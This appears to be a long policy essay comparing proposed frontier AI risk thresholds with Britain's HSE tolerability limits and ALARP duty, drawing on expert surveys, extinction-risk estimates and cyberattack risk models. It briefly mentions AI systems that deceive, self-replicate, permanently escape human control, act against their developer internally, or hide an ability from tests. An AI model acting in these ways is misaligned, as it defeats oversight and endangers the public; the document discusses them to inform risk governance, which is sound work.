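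Developers prefer capability thresholds because they can test a model's capabilities directly. But the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well society can defend itself. A company that looks only at capabilities learns whether a disaster is possible but not how likely it is. It may be stricter than necessary or unknowingly accept far more risk from hacking than from biology.

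Koessler and colleagues suggest two ways for a company to use a risk threshold. The company can apply it directly, by estimating the risk before a training run or release, adding safeguards if the estimate is too high, and estimating again. Or it can use the risk threshold to set its capability thresholds. To do this, the company traces the steps from a model's abilities to the harm, finds the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold, and then tests its models for that level of ability.

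Suppose the limit on the added risk of a biological attack is 1 in 10,000 a year. Analysts think there is a 1 in 50 chance each year that a capable group makes a serious attempt, and that a certain model would raise the group's chance of success by 2 percentage points. The added risk is 1 in 2,500 (1/50 × 2/100), four times the limit. The developer could release the model only with safeguards that remove at least three-quarters of that risk. A weaker model that raised the chance of success by half a percentage point would be exactly at the limit, so that level of ability becomes the capability threshold. If serious attempts are five times as likely as the analysts think, a model at the threshold carries five times the permitted risk, and the developer could not discover the mistake by testing the model.

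Koessler and colleagues also describe the British arrangement of two limits with the ALARP duty between them. They say ALARP keeps up the pressure to reduce risk, but note that critics call it vague, too cautious and bad for innovation. They add that a regulator could put a different rule in the middle, such as a duty to inform the company's board. This would be much weaker, because HSE relies on the ALARP duty for most of its protection, and informing a board does not by itself make anything safer.

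### Should the number decide?

Once a company has built a model and estimated its risk, it has a strong incentive to conclude that the risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting the limit beforehand makes this harder. A limit also ties the estimate to a decision, so the company can't just publish the figure and carry on. Because the limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, developers are free to find better ones.

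Their main argument against risk thresholds is that the estimates are unreliable, partly because companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about hostile groups and society's weak points. A firm limit could also encourage a company to produce a low estimate. One remedy is to have separate assessors judge each stage of an attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon, so that no single person controls the result.

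Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that its developers cannot foresee them all or be held responsible for them all. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already face this problem, because causing harm does not always make someone liable for it. A regulator could limit the threshold to large-scale harm from single events, especially where no other business is involved between the developer and the harm.

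They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. Crossing one might oblige a company to run more tests, or to notify a regulator with the power to stop the release. A company could keep a capability threshold that seems too lax by its own estimates, if it has good reason to distrust those estimates or if the capability brings substantial benefits.

This caution makes sense when estimates are poor, but a poor estimate can be too low as well as too high. HSE responds to uncertainty by asking for stricter precautions. Under a rule closer to HSE's practice, a high estimate would be enough to block a release, but a low one would not excuse a model that had crossed its capability threshold.

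HSE does not let a company use benefits to justify a risk above the upper limit, but Koessler and colleagues point out that a regulator should still consider them when deciding where to set the limit. Maritime regulators did this by calculating the ratio of risk to benefit in aviation, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applying the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits because it leaves out much of the value of scientific discoveries. Copying a limit from another industry would also be difficult, because the highest acceptable frequency for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

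A limit also has to state which risks it covers and over what period. American regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, roughly the sum of the old limits. An AI limit could likewise cover one kind of attack or every kind. A limit on harm within 12 months would fit a company's yearly planning but miss harm from a weapons project that took three years.

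### From a limit to a working rule

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a procedure for applying a risk limit. The developer starts with a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. It then chooses a measure of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and a measure of how well its safeguards work, such as how often users get round them. For each level of danger, it sets the level of protection needed to stay within the tolerance.

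Campos and colleagues give an invented example in which a model that scores 60% on a hacking benchmark called Cybench must have a specified level of security against theft, to keep the yearly risk of about $500 million in economic damage below 1%. If the developer can't reach that level, it must stop development until it can. They observe that few safeguards exist against the most serious harms, so in practice a developer may have to limit the model's capabilities.

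Campos and colleagues would question experts in several rounds to connect a test score with real harm. They might ask which hacking tasks a model would have to perform to make a criminal group 10 percentage points more likely to get malicious software into a large American company, and then use those tasks as the test. They want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to weaken the rules.

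They describe the tolerance as a budget of risk that developers may "spend" on different capabilities. This conflicts with ALARP. Suppose the tolerance is 1% a year, a model's risk is 0.9%, and a cheap safeguard would reduce it to 0.3%. The budget would let the developer refuse the safeguard because the risk is already within the tolerance, but ALARP would require the developer to adopt it.

Someone must also be responsible for the risk budget. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, but they propose that each developer set its own until regulators act. If six developers each accepted a 1% yearly chance of causing the same kind of disaster, and the risks were independent, the yearly chance of at least one such disaster would be nearly 6%.

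Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, also point out that society accepts risk from all the companies at once. They want companies to sort their systems into common tiers, such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", with safeguards agreed in advance for each. A developer would classify a system before training, reassess it at set points before and after release, and not deploy it if safeguards could not reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

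As an illustration, the memo suggests that a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. These figures are not yet risks in HSE's sense because they do not specify a period or a number of people. The memo accepts that each category needs supporting numbers. Cyberattacks are the most promising place to start, because organisations already report incidents and small attacks should give some warning of larger ones.

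The experts would use detailed scenarios where they thought numbers would be too uncertain, and capabilities where scenarios also fail. This order is sensible, but under it, the measurement is least direct for some of the gravest dangers. The memo names loss of human control as a harm whose severity is especially hard to estimate.

### Leaving room for error

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) requires a safety margin to account for uncertainty. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain that the margin must allow for tests that understate what a model can do, improvements to the model after testing, and safeguards that people evade. For example, a developer might decide that a model scoring 50% on some test would be too dangerous to release. If the test could understate the model's ability by 10 points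 and later improvements could add another 10, the developer should treat 30% as the limit.

The code also requires developers to give their reasons for releasing a model. If the risk is still unacceptable after they add safeguards, they must add more, hold the model back or withdraw it. But they may express the risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of as a probability, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare companies' decisions. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' own thresholds often leave out the safety margin.

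*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposes wider margins. For models whose weights (the numbers that make them work) are published, it suggests setting the threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert, because the developer cannot take such a model back. It would ignore safeguards when setting some thresholds, because users can often get round them. It also suggests that a developer could compare the limit with the top of the estimated range. Suppose a study finds that a model raises attackers' success by 3 points, but the true figure could plausibly be between 1 and 7. The model would pass a limit of 5 if the developer used the average of 3, and fail if the developer used the top figure of 7. The developer should then run a larger study before relying on the result.

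Raman and colleagues use "intolerable" differently from HSE. They define intolerable risks as risks of severe harm, including harm to public safety, human rights, equality and social norms. HSE can tolerate such a risk if it is improbable enough and properly controlled. A company and a regulator could therefore both promise to prevent intolerable risks but mean different risks.

Ziosi and colleagues, who set out to list problems without solving them, ask how a developer should combine risks as different as cyberattacks, weapons and discrimination, and whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable. Some industries allow a company to add risk in one place if it achieves an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. HSE's upper limit supports the opposite approach, because it protects each person regardless of what others gain. On that principle, making computer networks safer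 could not offset a model's intolerable risk of enabling a biological attack.

### Can ALARP cope with infinite severity?

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) mainly discuss safety cases. They want developers to start one before training, remove hazards where possible, reduce those that remain, and record the residual risk that someone then decides to accept. They also note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They say that ALARP eases this problem.

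Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.
2. The severity of an existential catastrophe is infinite.
3. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, gives an infinite risk.
4. A risk assessment would therefore reject every model with any chance of causing such a catastrophe, however careful its developer.
5. ALARP lets the developer ask whether a further safeguard is worth its cost. If the cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement, the developer may choose to deploy the model anyway.

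The last step leaves out the upper limit. In HSE's framework, ALARP justifies carrying on only when the risk has already been shown to be below the intolerable region, and it can't be used to show that. An infinite risk is above any limit, so the developer could not rely on ALARP to justify carrying on.

Infinite severity also causes a problem for the cost test, because any safeguard that reduces the probability at all then has infinite benefit. No cost could be grossly disproportionate, so the developer would have to adopt every precaution that helped at all, including never releasing the model. The developer can avoid this by giving the catastrophe a finite value, for example by counting the people alive today. But then the second step of the argument is false, and the risk assessment gives a finite answer without ALARP.

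Feakins and colleagues could reply that inspectors mostly rely on good practice and judgement instead of this calculation, and that people can often agree, without putting a value on human extinction, that a safeguard is not worth having. This is a fair defence of ALARP as a way to choose between safeguards, but it doesn't establish that the remaining risk is low enough. Two developers could each adopt every reasonably practicable safeguard and still end up with very different risks, one with a model that has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a catastrophe each year and the other with a model that has a 1 in 100 chance. Both would have met the ALARP duty, and only a risk limit would stop the second.

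They also make the "risk owner" responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. In Britain, inspectors and courts can challenge that decision. An AI developer that acts as its own risk owner without those checks decides on behalf of everyone its model might harm.

Campos and colleagues offer a more promising way to avoid multiplying by infinity. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would describe the harmful event in words and limit its probability. A regulator could, for instance, require the yearly chance of a model permanently escaping human control to stay below a stated figure. Severity would still affect the choice of figure, because those who thought extinction incomparably worse than other disasters would argue for a lower one. Below the limit, a regulator could require further precautions on the basis of sound engineering, as HSE does when it distrusts the probabilities,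 or give the harm a finite value in the cost test.

### Who should choose the figure?

Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four industries, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies must show that their products meet the standard, whereas AI depends mainly on companies governing themselves. Governments sometimes set different standards. France's limit on how often a reactor core may be seriously damaged is ten times stricter than America's, but every operator within each country must meet the same limit.

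Koessler and colleagues favour having regulators set risk limits because the harm would fall mostly on people outside the company, so the company has little incentive to set a strict limit itself. Campos and colleagues agree, and want regulators to use a democratic process. Until regulators set limits, they want each developer to publish its own risk tolerance, consult the public, and justify any significant departure from the standards of other industries.

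Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to take part in their *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, most of them from a network of AI policy specialists run by the OECD, an international organisation of mainly wealthy countries. In September and October 2024, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and about 127 answered the questions on who should set thresholds.

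| Who should set the thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | +1.08 |

Leaving the decision to companies was the least popular of the 98 statements, followed by leaving it to them temporarily, which is close to what happens now. The experts strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below the thresholds (1.44).

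The support for panels is harder to interpret. Respondents rated each option separately, so they did not have to choose between a panel that makes the decision and a government that consults a panel. It is also easy to support a panel that includes everybody. Nearly half of those who gave a location lived in the United States or Britain, and the researchers call the results suggestive rather than authoritative.

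The experts also supported the main parts of the British framework. They agreed that there should be a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), and that companies should add safeguards when risk falls between these levels, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90). But they were neutral on whether there should be exactly two levels (0.02), so they may not have endorsed the framework as a whole. They were also neutral on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically prevent a release (0.00), mainly because they did not trust the risk estimates.

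The experts slightly supported setting risk thresholds by expert opinion, other industries' limits or cost-benefit analysis, but not by the risks people seem to accept in everyday life (−0.02), which HSE largely relied on.

Koessler and colleagues' main recommendation is to base capability thresholds on risk thresholds. People working in the private sector were neutral about this on average (−0.08), while the rest supported it (0.70). Not all of the private-sector group worked for AI developers, but the result suggests that companies may not adopt the idea unprompted.

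### The people who bear the risk

None of these experts could consent on behalf of the people a frontier model might harm. When Schuett and colleagues asked whose views should inform the thresholds, the experts rated AI companies (1.12) above the individuals most affected by the risks (1.04) and the public (0.66). Some respondents worried that ordinary people lack the technical knowledge to contribute.

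The distinction between affected people and the public makes sense for a chemical works, which endangers its neighbours and hardly anyone else, but it largely disappears for a technology that could harm people anywhere. Estimating the chance of an engineered pandemic takes technical expertise, but forming a reasonable view on what chance would be too high takes much less.

Opinion polls could show what risk the public would accept, and Caputo and colleagues suggest surveying the people affected. Schuett and colleagues did not attempt this. They ran an open consultation alongside their survey, but they did not ask participants what probability of disaster they would tolerate, and the sample of 45 was small and unrepresentative. A good poll would have to present the risk in more than one way, because people might well accept a 1 in 10,000 chance each year but reject a 1 in 100 chance over a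 century, which is about the same risk.

Even a well-designed poll would not amount to consent, because a majority cannot agree to a risk on behalf of someone who refuses it. The British institutions HSE relied on at least gave objectors a way to be heard, but people in other countries have no such access to the institutions that govern an AI developer. An American regulator could weigh the interests of American voters, but a model it regulates might also endanger people in Kenya or Brazil, who have no vote in the United States. The experts wanted internationally consistent thresholds (1.14), and at Seoul 27 countries and the European Union said they intended to define them. An agreement between governments would represent more of the people at risk, although many governments do not represent their own citizens well.

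Companies know most about their models and could publish a risk limit immediately, but they profit if it is lax. A panel can bring in people whom companies and ministers would not otherwise hear, but it cannot enforce its conclusions and voters cannot remove it. A regulator can enforce a limit and answers to an elected government, though Britain's nuclear industry shows that regulators may also have reasons to be too cautious. The best arrangement would probably be for a panel to deliberate in public, elected governments to choose the limit, regulators to enforce it, and companies to have to prove that they meet it. Many of the people exposed to the risk would then have a way to challenge the limit and get it changed, though they would not each have a veto.

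Until governments act, a company's own risk limit is better than none, provided the company publishes it before it knows how risky its next model is. Outsiders can then check whether the company kept to it. If the company publishes the limit only after estimating the risk, it may have chosen the limit to fit the estimate.

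## Estimates of AI risk compared with the limits, 2024 to 2026

A company has to estimate its risk before anyone can tell whether it has kept to its published limit. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. The estimates are still unreliable, but by late 2026 there were many more of them, and some are so far above the British limits that they would remain above them even after correcting for a very large error.

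### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries about 24 kinds of harm. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. The surveys began in September 2025, and 214 people completed all three rounds. Experts rated the severity of only those risks they knew about, so 34 to 163 people rated each one.

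For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Severe" covered up to a million deaths or losses of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy or privacy.

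Experts estimated the chance of catastrophe under two scenarios. In the first, companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. In the second, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average estimate for the five risks that the panel rated most severe.

| Risk | No new safeguards (95% confidence interval) | With pragmatic safeguards |
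|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, hacking, weapons design and self-replication, whether the harm comes from misuse, a system with the wrong goals or an accident. This category overlaps with weapons and cyberattacks, so adding the percentages together would count some risks twice. The intervals show how much the average might vary with a different group of similar experts, but not how wrong all of the experts might be.

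The second scenario is closer to ALARP because it assumes people take the precautions that are worth their cost. The panel still put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more for each of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described this scenario in a single sentence, so the experts may have imagined quite different safeguards.

### Millions of times above the line

If the risk is the same every year, a 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year:

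1 − (1 − 0.215)^(1/5) = 0.047

Saeri and colleagues observe that even a 10% chance over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. If a regulator extended the British line for industrial accidents, 0.01/N, to a million deaths, the limit would be one such accident in 100 million years. The panel's figure is 4.7 million times that limit. With pragmatic safeguards, the yearly chance falls to 2.5%, which is still 2.5 million times the limit.

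These ratios are rough, partly because a disaster could count as catastrophic without killing anyone. Even with pragmatic safeguards, the panel gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe and inequality and unemployment an 11% chance. Some experts were probably thinking of very large financial losses. At the usual American value of about $10 million per life, $100 billion equals 10,000 deaths rather than a million. The line would allow an accident that killed 10,000 people once in a million years, and the panel's figure is 47,000 times that frequency.

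HSE also intended its limit for a single industrial site, while the panel considered every AI system in the world. Saeri and colleagues stress that their figures summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and nobody has observed AI for long enough to know how often it causes catastrophes.

A reader can allow for all three problems by making three assumptions that favour AI: only one in 1,000 of the panel's catastrophes would kill a million people, the experts overestimated the chance of catastrophe by a factor of 100, and AI as a whole could use the combined allowance of Britain's roughly 1,700 major hazard sites. The third assumption would raise the limit to about 1 in 59,000 a year.

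| Adjustment | How far the estimate exceeds the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7 million times |
| Experts overestimated by a factor of 100 | 47,000 times |
| One catastrophe in 1,000 kills a million people | 4,700 times |
| Combined allowance of 1,700 sites | 2,800 times |
| Overestimate, and few catastrophes kill a million | 47 times |
| Overestimate, and combined allowance | 28 times |
| Few catastrophes kill a million, and combined allowance | 2.8 times |
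| All three | Within the limit, at about a thirty-sixth of it |

The estimate exceeds the limit under any two of these adjustments, but not under all three. The choice of allowance is the most debatable, because an AI catastrophe could kill people anywhere. If every country had as many hazardous sites per person as Britain, and each site were exactly at its limit, the world's combined allowance would be about 1 in 500 a year. The panel's unadjusted figure would be 23 times higher than that, but either of the other two adjustments alone would bring it within the limit. This allowance is far too generous, because it assumes that thousands of sites could each kill a million people, which no chemical works could do.

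### The chance that one person dies

HSE's limit for individual members of the public, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, is simpler to apply because it doesn't have to be extended to larger accidents. Human extinction would kill everyone, so its yearly probability is part of each person's yearly chance of death. If that probability is more than 1 in 10,000, the risk exceeds the limit for everyone.

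Public attention to AI risk surged after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger of extinction, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026).

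A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, which is 100 times the public limit and ten times the limit for workers. To fall within the public limit, the estimate would have to be below about 0.1% for the decade.

Engineers work to much stricter standards for buildings, where far fewer lives are at stake. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online essay, lists the failure rates that several industries accept. European designers aim for a yearly chance of structural failure of about 1 in 10 million for a concert hall and 1 in 780,000 for an ordinary office building. The essay also cites the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper whose 1 in 16 yearly chance of collapse was unacceptable. That chance, about 6%, is not much higher than the panel's 4.7%. However, engineers calculate design targets using familiar materials and loads, while Hubinger's figure is one person's judgement about something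 that has never happened.

City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reported that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which might emerge when AI systems improve themselves. The yearly average of 1% implied by his estimate therefore probably overstates the danger now and understates it later. If the whole 10% fell in the second half of the decade, the risk in those years would be about 2% a year. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate could consistently tolerate the release of today's models while considering the race to build their successors intolerable.

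The test for individuals gives a very different answer for a disaster that kills a million people. Suppose such a disaster has a 4.7% chance of happening each year and is equally likely to kill anyone among the world's 8.2 billion people. Each person's yearly risk is then:

0.047 × 1,000,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000 = 0.0000057

This is about 1 in 170,000, well within the public limit. The disaster would have to kill about 17 million people before the average person's risk reached 1 in 10,000. A regulator that used only the individual limit could therefore accept a roughly 1 in 20 chance every year of a disaster that killed a million people. The regulator would need a limit on societal risk to prevent this.

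### Lower estimates and doubts

Some researchers are more pessimistic than Hubinger. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. But The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that many serious researchers give much lower figures. It added that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that a subjective probability of an unprecedented event is not a measurement.

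Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, counts even moderate probabilities of mass extinction among "the most extreme views of risk". In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), he argued that these views had reached the public because fear is the simplest story to tell. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall described security experts who thought the recorded incidents called for tighter oversight, not panic. HSE's framework would also support tighter oversight, even of a tolerable risk.

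Forecasting tournaments, in which people predict events and debate their reasons, have also produced lower figures. Saeri and colleagues cite one in which forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Spread over 75 years, that is about 1 in 2,500 a year, four times the public limit. An estimate below about 0.75% for the same period would be within the limit.

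Tournament estimates of the chance of a disaster by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. These are much lower than the panel's figures, but one tournament counted only disasters that killed at least 800 million people. If all the tournaments used that definition and their estimates cover five years, the highest estimate is about 0.07% a year. If such a disaster killed 800 million people, each person's yearly risk of death would be about 1 in 15,000, which is within the public limit. If it killed everyone, the risk would be seven times the limit.

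| Estimate | Yearly chance of the event | Average person's yearly risk | Compared with the public limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: extinction, above 10% in a decade | Above 1% | Above 1 in 100 | More than 100 times higher |
| Tournament: extinction, 3% this century | 0.04% | 1 in 2,500 | 4 times higher |
| Tournaments: 800 million deaths, 0.35% by 2030 | 0.07% | 1 in 15,000 | Within the limit |
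| Delphi panel, if each catastrophe kills a million | 4.7% | 1 in 170,000 | Within the limit |

Even the lowest tournament estimate would be 1.6 million times what the line for industrial accidents allows. A 0.01% chance over five years is 1 in 50,000 a year, while the line would allow an accident that killed 800 million people only once in 80 billion years. But the line carries less authority than the individual limit, because HSE never meant it for disasters of this size and did not enforce it strictly even at chemical works. Whether AI breaches the individual limit depends on whose estimate of extinction a regulator believes.

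Specialists may tend to give high figures. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that each expert rated the dangers they might worry about most. In long-range forecasting, specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than do superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. That record, though, mostly concerns events frequent enough to check. However, Saeri and colleagues say that their panel's judgements were broadly within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms.

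Waiting will not settle the disagreement soon, because a year without a catastrophe is likely whichever figure is right. The chance of such a year would be about 95% if the true risk were 4.7% a year, and about 99.95% if it were 0.047%.

A sceptic could reasonably believe that the chance of extinction is only 0.05% over the next decade. That is 1 in 20,000 a year, half the public limit, so the risk would not be intolerable on this test. It would still be 50 times the level that HSE considers broadly acceptable, and developers would have to justify refusing any further precaution.

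### Building an estimate from steps

Hubinger's figure and the panel's averages are hard to check because each covers a long sequence of events. Risk modellers divide the sequence into steps and estimate each one, as nuclear engineers do. Ziosi and colleagues point to a 2025 proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues that adapts methods from nuclear power and aviation for identifying and analysing risks.

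The most detailed example concerns hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates the yearly damage:

damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The modellers divide an attack into stages, such as getting into a network, moving through it and encrypting files. To find the attack's chance of success, they estimate the chance of passing each stage, given that the attacker passed the one before, and multiply the results. They first use records of past attacks and experts' advice to estimate the damage without useful AI. Then they ask how each number would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty.

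The following figures are invented. Suppose criminal gangs attack small companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An attack has four stages, and AI raises the chance of passing each one from 50% to 60%.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per gang each year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.25% (0.5⁴) | 13% (0.6⁴) |
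| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected damage each year | $31 million | $140 million |

None of the four factors grows to much more than double, but the expected damage rises about 4.5 times. A developer that measured only one effect, such as help with writing malicious software, would miss most of the increase.

Errors multiply in the same way. Suppose each of the four factors in the last column could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the total will typically be wrong by a factor of about four, for a range of $35 million to $560 million. If all four errors go the same way, the total is wrong by a factor of 16, for a range of $9 million to $2.2 billion. The second case is quite possible, because an expert who overrates AI in one step may overrate it in all of them. Murray and colleagues allow for this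 by drawing every number in each run of the model from the same expert.

Murray and colleagues compared nine cybersecurity experts' estimates of the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small companies with those of five simulated experts, each a language model playing a particular specialist. The two groups mostly agreed on the chances of success, differing by 6% on average. They disagreed much more on quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. The groups' estimates of the total increase in damage could differ by more than a factor of ten. One human expert's estimate of the number of attackers with AI was only a third of the number without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value.

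In the models, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions yet, but they think the figures are worth publishing because experts can then identify the step on which they disagree.

Risk models need more work before anyone can compare their estimates with HSE's limits. These models measure harm in dollars, not deaths, even though an attack on a power grid or water supply could kill people. Ransomware attacks are common enough to provide some data, but there has never been a catastrophic loss of control of an AI system. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that the first models of such dangers must depend heavily on expert judgement, and notes that America's nuclear regulator uses it too. But nuclear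 experts also have failure data, while a model of AI takeover would consist almost entirely of judgements, so its estimates would probably be wrong by much more than a factor of ten.

An error in an estimate matters more when the estimate is close to the limit. The tournament estimate of extinction risk is only four times the public limit, so an error of a factor of ten could easily reverse the result. The same error would not change the result for an estimate that differs from the limit by a factor of a million.

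### The demand for published numbers

Companies know most about their own models, so they could narrow the range of estimates by publishing theirs. Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about extinction from AI, ask them to do so in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They examined safety policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated December 2023 to March 2025. In these policies, no company stated how much residual risk it would accept or described a process for estimating it.

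Collman and colleagues want each company to estimate the total risk from its work, including dangers nobody has thought of, before and after safeguards. The company would also consider how likely it is to overlook a dangerous ability, to fail to detect one, and to lack an adequate safeguard against one. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. They write that having critics dispute a company's numbers would be "to some extent, the whole point".

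They believe superintelligence built with today's knowledge would most likely end in disaster, and they expect honest figures to show that companies should stop. But a company that disagrees has an equally good reason to show its calculation. Anthropic's risk reports have since given ratings in words, such as "low".

A company's own estimates might reveal a risk above the public limit, even if each one sounds reassuring to the people who chose it. Suppose a company believes there is a 10% chance each year that one of its models will have an ability that could lead to extinction, a 10% chance that its tests will miss that ability, and a 5% chance that extinction will follow if they do. The yearly risk is then 1 in 2,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05), which is five times the public limit.

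*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, which also considers the danger too high, gives the strongest reason for caution about such figures. It warns against regulation that asks companies for "fake low probabilities" and argues that abundant caution matters more than perfectly calibrated estimates. A company told to prove that a risk is below 1 in 100 million could always find assumptions that gave the required answer, but the chance of a mistake in its argument would be far higher than 1 in 100 million.

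This is a good reason not to let a low estimate excuse a company from taking precautions, but it doesn't justify keeping the estimate private. A company that published the calculation above would have to defend its claim that tests miss only one dangerous ability in ten. Outsiders could check that claim by training a model to hide an ability and seeing how often the company's tests found it.

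## What the duty would require of an AI developer relying on partial safeguards

Publishing a risk estimate shows outsiders how large a company thinks the risk is, but under ALARP the company would also have to show why it had not made the risk smaller. It would list the further precautions it could take, adopt those that were reasonably practicable, and justify rejecting each of the others.

### An invented release

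Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is better than its last one at biology, hacking and long unsupervised tasks. It would begin by listing the ways the model could cause a disaster. Criminals could use it to attack infrastructure or obtain a weapon. Someone could steal a copy and run it without its safeguards. The model could also act against its developer's intentions, possibly before any customer has access to it. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged that misaligned models were more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. A demonstration prepared for the release date would come too late to address the danger from internal use before release.

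The developer must then show that the risk is below the upper limit, because a risk above it is intolerable even if it is as low as reasonably practicable. Suppose a regulator has set a limit for frontier models and the new model only just meets it. The developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that, during its one year of service, the model will contribute to a disaster that kills a million people. That is 100 expected deaths. At an illustrative £2 million per death, removing the whole risk would be worth £200 million, and removing 1% of it would be worth £2 million. The disproportion factor this close to the limit is 10, so the developer must spend up to £20 million for each 1% of the risk it can remove.

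This imaginary limit is 10,000 times looser than the British line for industrial sites would be if extended to a million deaths. If the limit were as strict as that line, the cost test would require little further spending. Even if the line extended to the death of everyone on Earth, it would allow only about 0.23 expected deaths a year, so a developer who met it would never have to spend more than about £4.6 million a year on reducing the risk further.

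### Good practice set by a few competitors

Before making any calculation, the developer must adopt relevant good practice. An inspector at a chemical works can consult standards developed over decades. The nearest equivalent for frontier AI is the safety frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%.

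That gap would be useful to an inspector, because a company would struggle to call a commitment impracticable when a rival had already made it. The gap was widest for governance, where the median score was 20% and a company that copied the best existing commitments would have scored 75%. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. Both arrangements are common in other high-risk industries and cost little compared with training a frontier model, so a developer would probably find it hard to justify refusing them under ALARP.

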